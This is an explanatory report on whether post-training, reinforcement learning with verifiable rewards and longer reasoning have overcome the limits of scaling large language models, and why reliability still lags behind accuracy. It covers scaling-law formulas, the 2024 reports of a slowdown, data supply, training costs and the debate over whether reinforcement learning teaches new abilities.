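# Whether new methods have overcome the limits of scaling AI, and why reliability still lags

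## What scaling and reliability mean

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, write software and do office work. For most of the past decade, developers improved these models mainly by scaling, which means making them larger and training them on more text with more computation. In late 2024, employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told reporters that the newest and largest models were falling short of expectations. Models have become considerably more capable since then, partly through methods other than scaling. Reliability, or how far people can depend on a model's results, is a separate matter.

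### How developers make a model, and how people use it

A model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first stage, the model receives text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This process repeats across trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of outside experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

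Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training covers everything developers do to the model afterwards. They may train it further on chosen examples from one field, such as radiology. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones. People can judge the answers, or an automatic check can do so where the task allows one, such as running tests on a program the model wrote. Reinforcement learning that uses automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

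Inference is the use of a finished model to compute a reply to a request, token by token. The amount of computation can also vary here. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until it drowns. An ordinary model answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification. A reasoning model went through pencils, coffee beans and candles before correctly settling on the coffee bean. Every extra step takes computation, and the amounts have grown quickly. In the lecture *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Brown puts a ChatGPT query without reasoning at under a cent. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, worked for seconds and its successor, o3, for minutes. The systems Brown describes as current run for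 days or weeks.

Runs of that length need an agent. In the textbook definition, from *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), an agent is a language model plus a harness, the surrounding code that others call a scaffold. The scaffold assembles the prompt, reads the model's output, runs any tool the model calls, returns the result and repeats the process. To repair a faulty program, for example, the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the error message, and the model uses that message to write its next command. An agent's score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and the same model may do better or worse in a different scaffold.

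### The scaling law

During pre-training, developers mainly watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%.

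Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because no predictor can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the penalty for the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for the limited amount of text it was trained on. A and B set how large these penalties are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The exponents are small, so doubling the size of the model removes only about a fifth of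 the size penalty.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOP), so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to trade size against data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised that a developer with ten times the budget should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in about equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computation as DeepMind's existing model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test they ran.

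Scaling Chinchilla up with ten times the computation, split evenly between the model and the data, makes each about 3.16 times larger (the square root of ten). A hundred times the computation makes each ten times larger.

| Training compute | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
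| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The first tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 0.07. The second takes ten times as much computation as the first and lowers it by 0.05. Together, they halve the distance to the floor, and halving it again would take roughly another hundredfold increase. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law. A much more expensive model can improve on its predecessor by less than the predecessor improved on the one before, even if the law still holds. The law would be in doubt if the measured loss were clearly above the predicted loss.

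These numbers are uncertain, partly because the last row extrapolates to a model more than forty times the size of the largest one in the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla. The coefficients are also disputed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original fitting routine had stopped too early, as the DeepMind team confirmed, and rounding in the printed exponents made the error worse. With the new values, the worked example gives 1.97, 1.92 and 1.89, so the curve still flattens, but towards a higher floor.

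The correction supported the practical advice. The published coefficients implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20; the re-estimated ones imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later pointed out that the original paper is unclear about how parameters were counted. Three readings give counts that differ by up to 15.2%, but the ratio stays near 20 on all of them. The floor is less certain. Chinchilla was 0.25 above it on the published values and 0.16 above it on the new ones, so estimates of how much improvement is left differ by a third or more.

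### From lower loss to useful ability

People want correct answers and working code from a model, and its loss is only loosely related to how well it produces them. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, but it did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and formal logic.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, it fell, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or rose suddenly. The same task could also follow different patterns in different experiments. Performance on one common-sense test improved steadily in one set of models but rose and fell in another. The data came from two existing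 collections of models, so the 39% may not hold elsewhere.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss corresponds closely to capability across changes in model size and design, provided that the pre-training data stay the same. Both findings can be true because, among models trained on the same data, loss is a fair guide to general capability but a much poorer guide to whether a model will succeed at a particular task.

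The formula also has no term for post-training or for computation at inference, so progress from either is not evidence for or against the law.

### Three meanings of "limit"

People who say that scaling has hit a limit may mean that scaling laws have stopped holding, that the inputs have run out, or that the next gain costs more than it is worth. These claims are easy to confuse. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a late-2024 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, has a headline about scaling laws breaking down, but part of its evidence is about a shortage of fresh text and the rising price of training.

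The only way to show that the scaling law has stopped holding is to train a larger model and measure whether its loss lies above the curve. Few people outside the AI companies can do this, because the companies publish little about how they train their most advanced models. Even a small deviation from the curve would not mean much, because researchers are still adjusting the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one collection of training runs, its error is about a third of the Chinchilla formula's when extrapolating to larger models, and less than half when extrapolating to more data.

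A scaling law can remain correct even when developers run out of the inputs it calls for. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with one trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion on about 216 trillion, when most large models were trained on about 300 billion. A developer without enough text can repeat what is available or generate more by machine. But the formula was fitted to runs that used less than one full pass through their data, so it may not hold for either approach.

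The economic limit depends on prices and alternatives. In the DeepLearning.AI article, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the cost of training the latest models at up to $100 million and thought it could reach $100 billion within a few years. If post-training or longer reasoning brings more improvement for the same money, a sensible developer will spend it there, even though larger pre-training runs would still work as predicted. Cheaper chips or more valuable uses can raise this limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use. This shift is consistent with either an economic limit or a shortage of text.

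### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the average share of tasks that a system completes correctly, and most published scores are accuracies. Reliability concerns how the system behaves around that average. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) base their account of reliability on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill. They ask whether a system gives the same result when someone runs it again, whether it still works when a request is reworded or a tool breaks, whether it can flag when it is likely to be wrong, and how much damage its mistakes do. In *New Paper*, their essay on the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people expect much the same of a reliable colleague. They add that consistency is not always welcome, since a creative-writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be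 useless.

A system that handles refund requests for a shop might get 90% of them right. If a clerk reads each decision before it goes out, the clerk approves 900 of every 1,000 and corrects the other 100, which may well be quicker than doing the whole job by hand. Without the clerk, the system is just as accurate, but 100 customers get the wrong answer and nobody knows which ones. Rabanser and colleagues likewise say that a system like this may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own.

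Even as an assistant, AI is useful only if the clerk can spot its errors and checking its work takes less effort than doing the task. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) argues that tools which try and fail to automate a task also make bad partners, because they interfere with the user's expertise.

The pattern of errors also matters. One refund system might always fail on requests in foreign currencies, which make up a tenth of the total, and handle the rest correctly. Another might fail on a random tenth of requests. The shop can send foreign-currency requests to the clerk and leave the rest to the first system, but it has no such rule for the second. If each system attempts every request five times, the first gets 90% of requests right on all five attempts. The second does so for only 59% if its errors are independent, although it gets almost every request right at least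 once. The reliability gap is the difference between what a system can do on some attempts and what people can count on it to do.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that all this stops mattering once accuracy is high enough, but for high-stakes unsupervised work they would want 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. A system that handles a million requests by itself gets 10,000 wrong at 99% accuracy and 10 wrong at 99.999%.

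## Why pre-training seemed to reach a limit, and what became of it

In September 2024 OpenAI finished a first round of training on a large new model known internally as Orion. By mid-November The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg had all reported that the biggest new models were disappointing their developers. The popular claim that scaling had "hit a wall" comes largely from those stories, which relied mostly on anonymous sources.

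### What the reports rested on

The Information published the first report. According to the passages in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who had tried it said it was better, but that the improvement was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One thought it might be no better than earlier models at coding. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, which draws on the same report, adds that Orion might also cost more to run.

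Reuters followed on 11 November with *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), which reported that Ilya Sutskever thought the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. His view carried weight because he had co-founded OpenAI and championed scaling there before leaving that year to start Safe Superintelligence. But "plateaued" is the reporters' paraphrase, and his quoted words are vaguer. He called the 2010s the age of scaling and said "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever", but gave no figures.

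Bloomberg's article, which TechCentral republished, came two days later. Two people said that Orion had missed OpenAI's targets and did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training. Three said that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had removed the words "coming soon" from its web pages about Claude 3.5 Opus, its planned largest model, and called this a marketing decision. One person gave Bloomberg another explanation, saying that Anthropic had trained the model and found it better than the old Opus, but by less than it should have been given its size and cost.

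The companies presumably measured all this carefully, but they published no loss curve, test score or parameter count. The leaks compared the models with what people had hoped for, which is a poor standard here because the scaling law itself can predict a smaller improvement. It does if OpenAI increased the computation by a smaller factor from GPT-4 to Orion than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and, because of diminishing returns, even if the factors were equal. The testers were also judging an unfinished product, since OpenAI was still putting Orion through months of post-training.

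Two of Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weakness partly on a lack of code to train on. Such a shortage could hold a model back at programming even if its overall loss fell exactly as predicted. The remark about Opus comes nearest to a test of the scaling law, because "should" implies that somebody had a prediction. But the remark comes from one anonymous person, and it is unclear whether the prediction concerned the loss, the test scores or the financial return.

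Almost everyone who spoke publicly had a stake in the answer. Safe Superintelligence had far less money than its rivals, as Obsolete points out, so Sutskever stood to gain if money mattered less. Altman, who posted "There is no wall", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both needed investors to believe in further progress. Amodei was more careful, telling a podcast that scaling laws were "empirical regularities" and that he would bet on their continuing but wasn't certain of it. In the same week, an experimental Gemini model debuted at the top of a well-known public ranking. That seems inconsistent with the leaks about Google, though a ranking of finished products doesn't show how much pre-training contributed compared with later steps.

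### How much text there is

The usual explanation for the apparent limit was that developers were running out of text. The best-known estimate of the supply comes from Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), they put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate excludes poor-quality text and already allows for training on the rest several times. Extrapolating from the past growth of training sets, they expected developers to be using the entire stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* still gives that range, with the warning that it holds only under certain assumptions.

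Hu and Tong, by contrast, wrote in 2024 that AI models had already exhausted all the easily accessible data in the world. Both statements can be true, because the remaining data is harder to collect and clean. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Stanford HAI, so a developer training on 30 trillion has used about a tenth of the central estimate. The rest may contain little of what the developer most wants, such as good code.

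The remaining margin is larger than it sounds, because using ten times the text takes a hundred times the computation when model and data grow together. Stanford HAI finds that computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, by a rough calculation, a hundredfold increase takes a little under four years, which falls inside Epoch's window. Companies often train small models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount because small models are cheaper to run, and this uses up the available text sooner.

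The simplest way for developers to stretch the supply of text is to reuse it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens and varied how often the text repeated. Repeated text was nearly as good as new text for up to about four passes. After that, each pass helped less, and eventually more repetition added nothing. Four passes make the supply four times larger, which is enough for sixteen times the computation if the model also becomes four times larger. But Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes this gain.

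Models can generate a seemingly unlimited supply of text, known as synthetic data, but they tend to reproduce what was common in their own training data and lose what was rare. In the research that Stanford HAI reviews, performance could collapse when synthetic text replaced real text. Later work avoided the collapse by keeping real text in the mixture, but adding more synthetic text did not necessarily improve the result. Mixtures of real and synthetic text sometimes made training five to ten times faster at large scale, though the resulting models were no better in the end than models trained on real text. Developers can therefore use synthetic data to save computation, but nobody has shown that it can replace missing human text in the pre-training of a large general model. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well mainly when they were small or had a narrow task.

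OpenAI may have had this problem with Orion. According to Obsolete, employees and researchers told The Information that synthetic data was making the new model resemble the older ones. Lila Tretikov, a former Microsoft executive, told Bloomberg that companies can generate any quantity of text but struggle to make it varied and good without human guidance. Synthetic data has worked better in post-training, where developers need far less data and, for some tasks, can check each example and throw away the bad ones.

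Better filtering of training data has probably done the most to restore progress in pre-training. Developers remove duplicates, discard bad pages and choose which text a model sees at each stage. The *AI Index Report 2026* gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with 32 billion parameters. The report describes its results on several benchmarks as comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4, which has an estimated 3 trillion parameters, and attributes them to careful handling of data.

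"Comparable" overstates how close the two models are. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, Olmo scores 78.1% and Grok 4 scores 92.7% in the report's own chart, so Olmo got about three times as many answers wrong. Both models also learned to reason in post-training, so a mathematics score is weak evidence of which had the better pre-training. The comparison does show that a small model trained on well-chosen text can now do what recently took a very large one, but it doesn't show how much a very large model would gain from such text.

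Meanwhile, the web is becoming a worse source of new human writing for training. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated that AI has generated slightly more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. Some companies now pay for text instead. In May 2025, the New York Times agreed to license its content to Amazon for training.

### What the next step costs

Even with enough text, a developer has to decide whether a larger model is worth its price. Hu and Tong describe training runs as gambles because a run ties up many chips for months, hardware failures become more likely as the system grows, and researchers may not know how good the model is until the run ends. Power shortages had also delayed runs. In October 2024, OpenAI's Noam Brown asked an audience whether anyone would train models costing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. Obsolete quotes him as saying,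 "At some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down." Brown was not a neutral judge, since he had worked on the reasoning model o1, the obvious alternative. But his point is about money, and it could be right even if the scaling law holds.

A model with more parameters also costs more to run after training, because it needs more computation for every token it generates. The company has to take the chips for it from other work. That autumn, Altman complained that OpenAI could not release as many things at once as it wanted and faced hard decisions about how to use its computing power.

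Orion's history fits this account well. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and described it as its largest model so far. Developers paid $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million tokens of output, against $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, the company's standard model. GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o, and in OpenAI's own tests it solved 36.7% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, compared with GPT-4o's 9.3%. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI sold for a fraction of the price per token, solved 87.3%. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to outside developers in July 2025. Anthropic never released a Claude 3.5 Opus; its next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

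Reasoning models do especially well at mathematics, and GPT-4.5 had other strengths, particularly in factual knowledge and writing. But the comparison was still important to a company deciding how to use its next chips.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5. Until then, each major GPT model had used far more than the last. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI could get more improvement, sooner, by spending on post-training a smaller model. It expected larger base models to become worthwhile again once companies had scaled up post-training enough to make it expensive. OpenAI has not published the compute for either model, so both the comparison and the explanation are Epoch's inference.

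### Whether pre-training recovered

Google made the clearest public claim that pre-training could still produce large gains. When the company released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the Gemini project's leaders, credited improvements in both pre-training and post-training. He said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, and that there were no walls in sight.

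This is first-hand testimony from someone who would know, but it was given on the day the product launched, and Google did not publish the numbers behind it. Better pre-training also need not mean larger pre-training. Google might have used more computation, better text, a more efficient design or all three, and only gains from more computation would show that scaling still helped.

Outsiders have few ways to check whether pre-training has reached a limit. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, training data size and training duration for several of their most expensive models. In 2025, developers released 80 of 95 notable models without their training code. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but this is weak evidence of a plateau because the companies with the largest models no longer report theirs.

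Estimates of training compute, however, have kept rising since 2024, which shows that the industry as a whole kept scaling up training, even if GPT-5 was an exception. But the totals do not separate pre-training from reinforcement learning, which has been taking a growing share. The bigger problem for this question is that Epoch may infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores when it can't calculate the figure from the hardware or from the model's size and data. Those estimates can't be used to test whether more compute still improves scores, because they already assume that it does.

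Both the 2024 claim that pre-training had stalled and any claim that it has since recovered are hard to check without knowing a flagship model's predicted and actual loss.

### The argument over whether scaling is fading

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between a model's computation and its performance has weakened. Small recent models often beat much larger ones from a few years earlier. She argues that adding parameters is a wasteful way to learn rare facts and patterns, and that better data, better post-training and more computation at inference now give more for the money. She concludes that the field has bet too heavily on size.

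Hooker's examples are sound, but they compare new small models with old large ones, so they measure how much methods have improved over the years. To show that size has stopped mattering, someone would have to train a small and a large model with the same current methods and find little difference between them. Companies that sell a model in several sizes still generally charge more for the larger ones and present them as more capable, which suggests that they do find a difference. Hooker has since co-founded a company that aims to build AI that adapts without enormous training runs.

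Sutskever makes a different argument. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". (The dates are loose, since a year earlier he had placed the age of scaling in the 2010s.) He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform models, though he did not claim that they would stop improving, because in his view they generalise far worse than people do. A model may score very well on hard tests and still make elementary mistakes in ordinary work. If he is right, more pre-training could keep lowering the loss while leaving much of the reliability gap in place.

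Arguments against reading too much into the plateau appeared soon after the first reports. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), accepted that gains from pre-training might be slowing. It compared the situation to the car industry when improvements to combustion engines were slowing and the first hybrid and electric cars were arriving. Post-training and longer reasoning were still improving quickly.

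This forecast has held up. The analogy misleads in one way, because an electric car doesn't need a combustion engine, whereas a reasoning model still starts from a pre-trained one. Obsolete noted the difficulty at the time. A better base model might need less reasoning to solve a problem, but if it is larger, each step of that reasoning takes more compute. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task. If base models had stopped improving, companies would be adding longer and longer reasoning to models that were otherwise almost unchanged.

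The most recent expert assessment comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel to review the field every five years. The panel's November 2026 report is worded more mildly than the headline of Constantin's (2026) coverage, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. In the first of its twelve takeaways, which Smith (2026) reproduces in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI of the past five years. It then says that scaling is "running into data and compute constraints", which are moving the frontier toward reasoning and computation at inference.

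According to Constantin, the panel's concern is with inputs: it thinks new high-quality data is running short and computation for the most advanced models costs too much. It expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to take over, a forecast close to that of Hooker, who was one of its twelve members. The panel does not claim that the scaling law has broken or that progress is ending, and it concludes in its last takeaway that another five years at the current pace should surprise people just as much.

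The panel also has reason to be cautious about forecasts. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) describes a talk on the report in which the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, set out to explain why insiders in the field had underestimated how far scaling would go.

### Which limit it was

Nobody has shown that the scaling law stopped holding. The 2024 leaks are consistent with a failure of the law, but also with the law holding and people having hoped for more improvement than it predicts. GPT-4.5 is weak evidence against a failure. It was better than a smaller model, but OpenAI published no loss for it, and the two models differed in more than size.

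The shortage of text was real, at least for code and other high-quality material, and developers have eased it but not ended it. Filtering gets more out of each token, and licensing adds some new ones. Repeating the data helps for about four passes. None of this creates the hundreds of trillions of new tokens that a model with ten trillion parameters would need, and the period in which Epoch expected the supply to run out has begun.

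The evidence is strongest for the economic limit. OpenAI built the larger model, charged up to thirty times as much for it as for its standard one, and withdrew it within months, while a small reasoning model did far better on problems whose answers customers could check. This limit lasts only as long as the alternative, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, stays cheap. The costs of these methods grow too, and each increase makes a larger base model better value by comparison.

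## Training by reinforcement on tasks that can be checked

Small reasoning models could compete with GPT-4.5 because developers had found a cheaper way to improve a model than making it larger. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), trains a model on its own attempts at problems. A program checks the attempts, so nobody has to write worked solutions.

### One step of training

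The training procedure gives the model a problem and collects several answers. The answers differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. A checking program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics, for example, the program compares the final answer with the known correct one.

The procedure next compares each answer with the rest of its group. In a widely used version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), answer i gets a score known as its advantage:

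A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for that answer, mean(r) is the average reward in the group, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The procedure adjusts the parameters to make the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. It also limits how much one update can change any answer's probability, and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

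A right answer counts for more when it is rare. If one of the eight answers is right, its advantage is 2.65, but if seven are right, each gets 0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) gives the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers as 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one answer is right and N is the number of answers. With 16 answers per problem, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time produces a mixed group 81% of the time. For a problem that it solves 0.1% of the time, the figure is 1.6%, and the paper estimates that a stable signal may take 10,000 answers or more. RLVR therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

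### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known public account of RLVR at large scale came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. The model is now old, but the account is still useful because it describes the training in detail. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and skipped the usual stage of training on human-written examples. At each step, the model answered each of 32 questions 16 times. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, and produced a model called R1-Zero.

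During this training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer, and the model increasingly went back over earlier steps or switched to another approach, although the rewards depended only on the final answer and its format.

R1-Zero, which was trained with RLVR alone, was good at mathematics but not yet a good assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was poor at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, with further stages of training on chosen examples and on human preferences. R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, at 79.8%, but much higher on a test of following instructions (83.3% against 46.6%).

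### New ability or better odds

R1-Zero may have improved because it learned to solve problems that had been beyond it, or because it learned to produce more often the solutions it already found occasionally. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek lean towards the second explanation. The pre-training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages of answers generated by OpenAI's models. The researchers think this allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

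Researchers try to separate the two explanations with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time, while a trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one.

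Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. Trained models did better than their base models with one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually moved ahead. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and 821 similar ones.

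| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's single-attempt score on new problems, but it did not increase the number it could solve in 256 attempts. Most of the decline in that number came after step 150. By then the single-attempt score was still rising quickly on the training problems but only slowly on new ones, so training too long on a small set may explain part of the decline.

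The evidence that base models catch up with trained ones is stronger than the evidence that they overtake them. Yue and colleagues compared six versions of the training algorithm, and at 256 attempts three of them scored very slightly above the base model on the new problems. On an easier set of 500 problems, all six did. The difference between base and trained models is clearer on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, where one base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23.

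A wrong argument can end in the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics. It had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of them. This suggests that the base model was not merely guessing, though the sample was small and the problems were fairly easy.

Several groups have replied that the training in these experiments was too short or of the wrong kind. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL, a project that trained a small model for about 2,000 steps and reported solution strategies that its base model lacked. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews both sides of the dispute and reports that ProRL's gains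 were largest where the base model had struggled most. It also cites work in which extra reward for correct answers that the model had given a low probability improved the model's results over many attempts at proving theorems.

Another reply is to count an answer as correct only if the written reasoning is also valid, and RLVR often looks better by this measure. But Tu and colleagues point out that the written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer.

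Later results also suggest that the outcome depends on how developers train the model. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied the number of answers the model gave to each problem during training. On hard problems, which the base model solved at most about 6% of the time, more answers per problem led to models that could solve a wider range of problems. The study compared only training runs, so it does not show that the trained models would beat their base model given enough attempts.

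Chen and colleagues report pushing a very small model past its original limit, raising its score on one set of problems from 2.6% to 14.2%. But they first trained it on several worked solutions per problem, many from a much larger model. That fits Yue and colleagues' finding that training a smaller model on R1's reasoning, a technique called distillation, expanded what the smaller model could solve, because the new material came from outside it.

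The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it in 256, so the usual test would probably count the problem as beyond it. If training raises the success rate to 50%, one side can call this a new ability, while the other can say the base model could already produce the solution. Either way, a user would notice only that the model now solves the problem half the time.

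Raising the odds of a correct answer improves reliability even if the model gains no new ability. Most people ask once, and a base model that produces at least one correct answer in 256 attempts helps only someone who can tell which answer is right. Cheng and colleagues found that on easier problems, training with more answers per problem mainly improved the worst result out of several attempts, making the model more consistent. RLVR can therefore narrow the reliability gap on tasks like those in its training, but it has not closed the gap. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, even with the best algorithm, the trained model scored over 40 points lower on one attempt than the base model did with 256 attempts.

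### How much more it can give

Developers at first used little computation for RLVR. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), or 3.75% of the computation used for its pre-training. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and xAI made a similar increase between its models Grok 3 and Grok 4.

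Ord (2025), in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated how much this growth improves performance by reading slopes off charts that OpenAI had published. On the chart for o1, a 100-fold increase in inference compute raises the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. In both cases, each tenfold increase in compute adds a roughly constant number of points, but reinforcement learning adds about half as many. Ord concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes about a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. On a later chart covering o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the score from about 26% to 88%.

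The figure of 10,000 is approximate. Based on the scores above, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,000 times the compute on the first chart and about 7,000 times on the second. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one company and mostly from one mathematics competition. Ord finds support in GPT-5, which needed about a third as many tokens as o3 to get the same score on two other tests. This fits his rule if OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning for GPT-5, but he infers that increase and has no figure for it.

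The comparison also treats the two kinds of compute as substitutes, although each makes the other more useful. Ord himself found that reinforcement learning allowed one early reasoning model to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. A base model without that training would probably have gained much less from a larger token budget.

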